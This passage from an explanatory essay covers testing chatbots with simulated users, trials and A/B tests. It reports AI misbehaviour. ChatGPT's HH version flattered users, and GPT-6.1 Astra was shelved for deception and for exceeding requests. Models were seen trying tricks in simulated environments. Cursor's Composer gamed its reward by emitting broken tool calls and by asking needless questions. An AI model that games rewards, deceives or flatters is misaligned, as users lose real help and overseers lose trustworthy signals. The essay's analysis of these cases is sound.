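If a developer wants to see a whole conversation, someone has to write the user's side. Another language model can do this cheaply, but it is usually more agreeable than a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, all handled by the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

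When GPT-4o played a customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with about 29% of people's. It was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. A simulated customer may open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one says she needs help with a return and waits for the agent to ask for details. Real customers also get angry. Afterwards, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more humanlike than people did.

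More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The choice of simulator also matters. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model simulating the user, replacing one version of Claude Sonnet with another. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two releases could mistake the resulting difference for a change in the product.

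These were all shopping and travel tasks. A person in crisis probably differs from a polite simulated user even more than an airline customer does, so a good score with simulated users is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for someone who is delusional or desperate.

Some researchers use simulated users to predict A/B test results. In *AgentA/B* (2025), AI agents played shoppers on Amazon and compared the full panel of search filters with a shorter one. The difference was in the same direction as in a large test on real people, but that would happen by chance half the time. The researchers present their system as a complement to tests on real users, not a replacement. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) describes a later approach that bases each simulated person on real behavioral data, so that teams can screen designs before a live test.

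Screening could be worthwhile even if the simulation is mediocre. Suppose a third of a company's ideas would make things worse, as at Microsoft, and a simulation catches half of these while wrongly discarding a tenth of the others. Out of 300 ideas, 50 bad ones and 180 others go on to a live test. Bad ideas then make up 22% of live tests instead of 33%, and half as many reach users.

### Paid volunteers

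A company can't learn from a simulation whether a month of using a chatbot makes people lonelier. To find out, it can recruit people who know they are in a study, pay them, and watch for signs of trouble. OpenAI's opt-in alpha phase also relies on willing testers, but researchers running a trial can follow participants for longer and ask them about their lives.

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran such a trial with 981 people over four weeks (Fang and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and dependence and spent less time with others. But the researchers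 did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did assign the dose. They wanted to know what happens when a chatbot acts like a friend, with jokes, displays of emotion and claims to have lived through things. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait. If h is the model's internal state while it writes and v is the vector for seeking a relationship, the researchers replaced h with

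h + λv.

Llama-3.1-70B behaves as usual at λ = 0, is warmest at +1, and is cold and formal at −1. Prompt instructions could have had a similar effect, but they are harder to adjust finely, and a participant can get the model to stop following them.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of five values of λ. Each participant talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or public policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation. An ethics board approved the work, everyone gave informed consent, and the researchers monitored participants throughout.

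The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold ones, but this advantage faded over the month. They made no measurable difference to emotional health. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect. They also had no clear effect on loneliness and social connection.

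Participants still became more attached to the warm versions. They scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and nearly 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. These effects peaked at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5, because people found the warmest version off-putting. The median model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28, so ordinary products were already near the dose with the strongest effects.

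In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. A company that ran an A/B test for only a day would have found the warm versions clearly more engaging and learned nothing about attachment.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They used software to block more than thirty assistants. The one-day group was the control, because people who gave up nothing might have guessed the study's purpose or dropped out at a different rate.

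Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. Those participants also saw more people in person, and some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change measurably. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks, so a company that looked for social harm only among users of companion apps could miss this effect.

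Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. But only 442 people answered that survey, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the control group. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, part of the difference could come from who replied. The trial also compared having an assistant with not having one, so a developer can't use it to decide which of two versions to release.

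### What volunteers and small samples miss

Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who depended on a chatbot for company or to keep a job would probably have wanted more, so the trial may have missed the people whom losing AI would affect most. Kirk and colleagues' sample resembled the British population in the characteristics the census records, but a brief conversation on weekdays as part of a study is unlike hours alone with a chatbot at night. Researchers can recruit heavy chatbot users and monitor them more closely, but those in the worst state may be unable to consent.

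Rare harms are a matter of arithmetic. If a harm strikes each participant with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about

p = 3 / n.

A trial with 2,000 people and no serious incidents can rule out only risks above about 0.15%. On a service with 100 million users, a risk just below that level would still harm almost 150,000 people. A paid trial large enough to rule out much smaller risks would be very expensive, and no ethics board should approve it if the researchers expect serious harm.

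Supporters of this approach reply that researchers can look for common warning signs instead. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they consider a signal of dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. A trial of 2,000 people can detect an effect of that size. The pattern is a reason for caution, but nobody has yet shown how many people with it later come to serious harm.

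Replay can detect rarer events than a trial can, but a sample of a million conversations will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could oversample the conversations where failure is most likely, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves a crisis. A developer replays 100,000 of these, and the candidate fails in 20, or 0.02%. That works out to one failure per 5 million conversations overall, which a random sample of a million would probably have missed. Oversampling works only for dangers that someone has thought to look for.

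A month-long trial can be useful even to companies that replace their models every few months. Kirk and colleagues measured the effects of a trait, warmth, so their findings can outlast the model they used. They also placed 100 existing models on the same scale of warmth by scoring their replies to test prompts. A developer could score a candidate model this way before release to see whether it had moved closer to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. However, the link between warmth and attachment was measured on a much smaller model than today's best and would need rechecking from time to time.

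When the developer tries the candidate on users, the earlier work provides a forecast to compare with the results. After a release, Williams and colleagues run the same checks on live conversations that they ran on the replayed ones. If a misbehavior is several times as common as forecast, the developer has a reason to stop the test before anyone complains.

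## Do the metrics show the harm?

A guardrail metric, like a forecast, can only reveal the kinds of misbehavior it covers. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had passed its offline evaluations and done well in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. People who trust guardrail metrics think OpenAI was tracking the wrong ones, while people who distrust them doubt that any set of metrics would have been enough.

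### The version that users preferred

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that some staff asked why that mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

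That month's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such a signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

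Engineers made many candidate versions and chose the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off, because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

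The company released HH anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call." The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and people complained right away that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began rolling HH back.

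OpenAI went back to GG, a version of ChatGPT from late March. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding.

GG was the version most people were using before HH, so it was presumably the control in the A/B test. A guardrail on flattery would have measured only how much worse HH was than GG, so it would not have shown that GG was already bad. A company also needs an absolute limit that every version has to stay within, including the current one.

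OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train HH, then judged it by the same kind of rating. Training on ratings makes a model better at earning them, so a high rating in the test was poor evidence that HH had improved in any other way.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine went to the hospital. HH can't explain most of these cases, because it was live for only a few days and the troubling conversations continued through the spring and summer. Altman and other leaders had begun receiving strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Reporters' cases also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. But OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations at the time, not psychological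 distress, so it had no measure of distress.

### Did the promised changes hold?

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it promised to let behavioral problems block a launch even if the A/B results looked good, give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its other evaluations and its A/B tests. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

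The evidence since then is mixed. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users said the new model was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company was again trying to raise a metric much like the one on which HH had done so well, though this doesn't mean that it made the model less safe to reach the goal.

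The best evidence that the promises were kept came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding assistant, in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier called the model state-of-the-art in software engineering and science, so it was giving up a strong product.

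Bad behavior can therefore block a launch at OpenAI, as the company promised. But users and testers disagreed about HH, whereas neither report on GPT-6.1 Astra mentions an A/B test in which people had liked the model. Deception is also easier to call a failure than excessive agreement is. It is still unclear what OpenAI would do with a popular version if the only objection was that it felt slightly off.

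### Why approval can rise with harm

People rate an answer soon after reading it, before they see its consequences. Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to shout at her sister. One version of the chatbot tells her she was, and another suggests that her sister had a point. She will probably prefer the first answer, even if it prolongs the quarrel. Her sister may suffer from it too, but the ratings don't include her view.

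In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Only some got a version that took their side. On a 7-point scale, people who used this agreeable version rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. If a company had run this as an A/B test with approval and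 return visits as its metrics, it would have chosen the agreeable version.

Experiments with another 1,605 people, who read replies about imagined conflicts, had similar results. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the less agreeable reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. Whether the reply was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to people's judgments. A company therefore can't solve the problem by making its chatbot sound less warm, and testers who check mainly for warmth may miss a plainly worded answer that endorses bad behavior.

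The study compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from people softening after criticism. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained that they chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live chats, partly to avoid distressing anyone. Some participants may have been right to stand firm. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later reconciled.

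Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same thing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, to look for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to believe something false, adopt the assistant's moral judgments in place of her own, or act against her values. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, Claude had confirmed a user's elaborate stories of persecution.

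The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held for all three types.

User ratings reflected some harms but not others. A few users sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." Conversations with signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief got more than average, and most of these users went on believing it. Users can only give a thumbs-down for harm they recognize, and someone who believes a false claim doesn't know they have been misled.

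Sharma and colleagues note that their classifier makes mistakes, that each rating covers a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. The share of flagged conversations also rose during 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. They couldn't tell whether the models were responsible, because the people giving ratings may have changed too. An A/B test that applied the same classifier to both arms could have distinguished between these explanations.

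Many developers train a preference model to predict which of several answers people would choose, then use its score as the reward signal instead of training directly on thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that disempower the user, they generated 32 answers and used the preference model to select one. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. So this reward signal neither encouraged such answers, as raw ratings might, nor discouraged them.

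Return visits can mislead for a different reason. One person comes back because the assistant is useful, and another because she has stopped talking to anyone else. Someone who got what he needed may not come back at all. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users become attached to a new version and start using it every day instead of three days a week, while nobody else changes. The average rises by 0.2 days a week, the same as if all 1,000 people used the assistant on one extra day every five weeks.

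### An experiment with a warmer chatbot

An experiment on Agnes AI, a chatbot from Singapore that can also make images, videos, slides and reports, shows how much a chatbot's tone can affect these numbers. For 18 days in December 2025, the company behind it randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to one of two personas (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*). Both personas used the same underlying model, but one system prompt made it warm, empathetic and engaging, and the other made it concise and neutral.

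People with the warm persona had 24.2% more exchanges with the chatbot (each a user message and its reply), started 8.1% more sessions, and created 12.3% more files. A company that measured success by engagement would have released the warm persona to everyone, and the extra files would have suggested that people were getting more done.

The averages combine groups of users who responded very differently. The researchers grouped users by their first message, which each user wrote before seeing the persona. In the first session, users who began with a practical task showed no significant change. Those who began by asking for information exchanged 15.9% more messages and created 18.7% more files. Those who began by socializing, which included seeking companionship or emotional support, exchanged 16.0% more messages but did not create significantly more files. The number of later sessions that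 opened with socializing rose by 49.4%, compared with 12.2% for sessions that opened with a task.

The effect also seemed to grow. The warm persona raised the number of sessions by 3.4% in the first six days, 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six, though the statistical evidence for this growth is fairly weak. A test that ended after a week might have found almost no difference in how often people came back.

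Li and colleagues did not measure whether users benefited. They counted files but did not check whether anyone used them, and they say that neither the number of files nor the number of separate goals shows that people achieved what they wanted. Since messages rose by more than files, people who talked to the warm persona produced about 10% fewer files per exchange (1.123 / 1.242 ≈ 0.90). They may have enjoyed the extra conversation or wasted their time on it. The experiment also did not measure loneliness, dependence, trust in wrong answers, or time spent with other people.

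These gaps matter because the people whose use grew fastest were socializing. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer chatbot made people more attached to it but not emotionally healthier. The company's data don't show whether the extra sessions on Agnes AI reflect the same attachment or harmless pleasure.

### How many people a test must harm before it can show the harm

A company could add a guardrail that counts serious harm directly. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate that this would be about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Many of them would presumably have shown such signs without a chatbot, so the company needs to know whether a new version raises the rate.

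Let p₁ be the rate in the control arm and p₂ the rate in the treatment arm. To detect the difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The first number in the brackets sets the significance level and the second sets the power. With p₁ at 0.07%, the formula gives these results:

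| Rise in the rate | Users in each arm | Extra people affected during the test | Extra people affected if 800 million get the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 33,600 | 24 | 560,000 |
| Up by half | 112,000 | 39 | 280,000 |
| Up by a tenth | 2.35 million | 165 | 56,000 |

A large chatbot company has enough users for any of these tests. A test with 33,600 people in each arm would usually detect a doubling, but it has only about 6% power to detect a 10% increase, barely more than its 5% false alarm rate. If the new version is harmless, a non-inferiority test would need about 2.2 million people in each arm to rule out a 10% increase.

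The third column is more troubling. For a rare harm, the expected number of extra cases is about

7.85 × (1 + 2 / r),

where r is the relative rise, so that r is 1 for a doubling and 0.1 for a rise of a tenth. The normal rate does not appear in this formula. If a harm is ten times rarer, the company needs ten times as many users, but about 24 more people must still come to harm before a doubling reliably shows up. A smaller rise takes more extra cases to detect, because it is harder to distinguish from chance.

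People who favor randomizing every change can point to the last column. If the company would otherwise release the version to everyone, a test that harms 165 people may prevent harm to tens of thousands. People who want to test offline first can reply that the company should not let even 24 people become psychotic to discover something it could have found by reading the model's answers. Both arguments are sound, and together they suggest that a company should use counts of rare harms to catch what its earlier checks missed.

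The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the company checks the results once, that users don't affect each other, and that the harm appears before the test ends.

It also assumes the classifier never makes a mistake. Suppose instead it catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 other users. It would then flag about 10.6 users in 10,000 in the control arm, almost half of them by mistake. If the true rate doubled, the flagged rate would rise by only about half, to 16.2. The test would need 67,000 people in each arm instead of 33,600, and about 47 extra people would come to harm instead of 24.

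A bigger test can correct for errors like these if they are equally common in both arms, but not for errors that the new version causes. A warmer chatbot may encourage people to talk about symptoms they already had, which would make it look more harmful than it is. A chatbot that agrees with a man's delusions may leave him calmer, and so less likely to write anything the classifier flags as distress.

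### Guardrails for conversations

A more practical guardrail measures what the chatbot does, because bad replies are far more common than the crises they might contribute to. Cheng and colleagues use the action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that affirm what the user did, excluding replies that are unclear either way. If the rate is 51% for the current version and 56% for the new one, a company can detect the difference with only about 1,600 users in each arm and one suitable conversation per user. It can also run the same check offline without users, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such audits before release.

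The ideal rate isn't zero, since users are often right. A company that only pushed the number down could end up with a chatbot that scolds people who have done nothing wrong. The test conversations should therefore include some in which the user deserves support and some in which the user doesn't, so the company can count both kinds of error.

Dependence has to be measured separately. Sharma and colleagues' classifier checks whether users consult the assistant compulsively, dismiss other sources of help or become distressed at the thought of losing access. These signs are common enough for a moderately large test to detect a change in them. The researchers published their prompts and categories so that other companies could make the same measurements. However, the classifier examines one conversation at a time, and dependence often develops over many. A company can link a user's conversations,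 but the user loses some privacy.

Checks on heavy users matter because an average over all users can hide a large effect on a few. Suppose a new version raises dependence by 5 points out of 100 among the 2% of people who use the chatbot most, and has no effect on anyone else. The average over all users rises by 0.1 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, detecting that rise takes about 628,000 users in each arm. Testing the heavy users separately takes about 250 of them in each arm, and an arm of about 12,600 users would include that many.

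The company has to identify heavy users from their behavior before the experiment. Otherwise, a version that turns light users into heavy ones would change who is in the group and make the comparison unfair. The company should also choose its subgroups in advance, to limit false alarms. Long conversations need a separate check. Sharma and colleagues found that when a conversation risked distorting the user's beliefs, the risk usually grew as the conversation went on, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

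A company could survey users two weeks later rather than straight away, so that they have time to see how the advice worked out. It could ask whether they followed the advice and would do so again. The low ratings from people who regretted sending Claude's messages suggest that they would answer these questions usefully. People who still believe something false would not, and those who are worst off may not reply. The company therefore has to compare response rates between the arms, and it should use the survey in addition to its direct measures.

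A long holdout can reveal effects that build up over time, as they seem to have done at Agnes AI, if the company compares dependence and wellbeing as well as use. But when the new version is safer, a holdout keeps some users on the less safe one. A holdout after GPT-5's release, for example, would have left some people with GPT-4o, which was worse at recognizing mental health problems. The company should end the holdout as soon as it has good evidence that either version is harmful, and it should not start one if it already knows that the old version is harmful.

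Finally, a company can let experienced testers stop a release. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake with HH was to trust its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had tried the model. Those testers were describing answers they had read, not predicting how users would react, so their judgment was less open to the objection that experts are often wrong, as they were about Bing's longer headlines.

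HH is only one case in which the testers were right, and OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often they have objected to a version that turned out to be harmless. A veto will sometimes delay a good model, but the delay can be short if the testers have to point to the specific replies that bother them. Engineers can then compare how often the new and current versions write such replies, and keep the check for every later release.

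## Does a small change stay small?

Testers can object only to replies they have read, so a developer also needs to know how much a change could alter the rest. EVOP relied on small changes to settings such as temperature having small effects. A system prompt has no such scale, and adding a sentence to it may leave most replies as they were but change a few greatly.

A staged rollout at 1% reduces how many people get the new version, but each of them still gets the full change.

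In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, wrote hateful replies and called itself "MechaHitler." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had accidentally restored some old instructions and was live for 16 hours before the chatbot was shut off. Grok's developer, xAI, then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what each part did. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct," another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked for engaging, humanlike replies. In a hateful thread, these instructions led Grok to join in. The three lines total a few dozen words, and most of them would look harmless to a reviewer.

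Still, some developers have improved live systems in small steps for months, and their results show how far the factory argument carries over.

### Climbing toward engagement at Meta

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Their reasoning is close to Box's. They treat engagement as a landscape of unknown shape, assume it is "reasonably smooth," and try to change the model enough at each step to make progress, but not so much that their measurements no longer apply.

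Each step starts with a sample of recent conversations. The team filters out private and unsafe material, drops near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators then compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. From their choices, the team trains a preference model that gives each reply a score r. The predicted chance that people will prefer reply A to reply B is

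1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of 1 means a 73% chance. Next, several chat models write replies to real users' messages, and the preference model picks the best ones as training examples. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the new chat model toward high-scoring replies.

Before release, the team calculates a win rate, which is how often the preference model scores the new version's reply above the old version's. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The team then runs a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm. It measures success by breadth, the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters, and depth, the amount of engagement among users who engage at all.

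These are the results for the eight versions after the launch. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7%* | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1%* | +3.8%* |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5%* | +18.2%* |
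| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9%* |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1%* | +19.4%* |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8%* | +11.2%* |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0%* |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, which is generous because version 8 had no significant effect and a slightly negative estimate for breadth. But the gains accumulated. If each version replaced the one before and the effects multiplied, breadth rose by about 21% and depth by about 74% over the eight releases. Meta's chart of engagement also rises over this period, though the researchers don't attribute all of the growth to the new models.

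Meta optimized for engagement throughout, with safety checks as limits. Classifiers screened the sampled conversations and blocked unsafe messages and replies during live chats. Before Meta released a new version, it also had to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output. These checks can stop a dangerous reply, but, as at Agnes AI, none of the published measures covers loneliness or dependence.

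### The version that went too far

Version 12 looked like the best model yet on users' conversations, where the preference model favored its replies 70.7% of the time. On internal conversations, held by staff and hired testers, the win rate was only 43.7%. Real users then engaged less deeply than before. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce replies that the preference model couldn't score reliably, so its scores rose without it becoming more engaging.

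A preference model is reliable only near the data it was trained on. Meta trained one on annotations up to late September 2024, and it agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. On live test chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. In an A/B test of fresher training data, a model trained on messages from the latest version's users had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than a copy trained on messages from earlier versions' users.

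After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%. The researchers write that versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, but in their own results, version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, along with the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also did well, with a win rate of 66.5%. The win rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish version 12, the failure, from the successes. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes it better, at 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. One failure can't establish a threshold, but a large disagreement between two measures is a sensible reason to stop, and the team can see it before any user gets the new version.

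Small changes can also add up in an area that nobody is monitoring. The model's score on MBPP, a test of simple programming, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14, though no single release lowered it by more than 7.4 points. Its score on HumanEval, another programming test, was 76.2% in both versions. The loss may not matter, since few people ask an Instagram character to write code, but a chatbot's patience with distressed users could decline in the same way.

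Even a trait that earns no reward can drift. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before the preference model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the model's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### A new model every five hours

Cursor, a coding tool now named Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports, took far more frequent steps. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it on users' reactions. In a simplified version of their reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing earns 0. If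 the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favors suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and silence otherwise.

Releasing a version and collecting enough data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users mainly lost suggestions they would have rejected. This setup is about as close to Box's factory as a live AI system gets, because there are plenty of trials, the result arrives within seconds, and users can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance.

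Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage because it edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar loop that can produce a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) about every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint offline and releases it if nothing has gotten significantly worse.

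The main reason to train on live use is that a simulation can copy a programmer's computer much better than the programmer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says models also sometimes recognize a simulated environment and try tricks there that they wouldn't use in real work. Cursor wants each cycle to be fast because the method works best when the feedback comes from the model it is about to update. With older feedback, training is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

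In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are useful gains, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals.

A seven-day test like Meta's would span about 34 checkpoints at this pace, so Cursor can't test each one for a week. Offline tests can catch a checkpoint that is much worse than the last, but they are less suited to detecting a slow decline. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks, and each checkpoint lowers its success rate by a thousandth of its value. Detecting one such drop with 80% power takes about 10.5 million tasks in each arm. After 30 days and 144 checkpoints, the success rate has fallen to 52%, and detecting the decline by comparing the current checkpoint with the one from a month earlier takes only about 600 tasks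 in each arm. A company that releases this often should therefore keep an old checkpoint and regularly compare the current one with it.

### How training found loopholes

Composer's training found two loopholes that raised its score through behavior nobody wanted.

An agent reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to write a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task, because a discarded example could never lower its score. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. An attempt with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, so having the attempt discarded is better. Cursor deliberately let Tab avoid a penalty in a similar way, by staying silent, because silence is the right response to an uncertain guess. But when Composer avoided the penalty,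 someone who had asked for help with a hard task got a broken tool call. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem, but they fixed it by counting broken calls as failures.

The other loophole was asking questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It therefore began asking users to clarify their requests when an edit was risky. Such questions are often a good idea, but the reward never penalized them either, so Composer asked more and more, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team caught this by monitoring that share and changed the reward to stabilize it.

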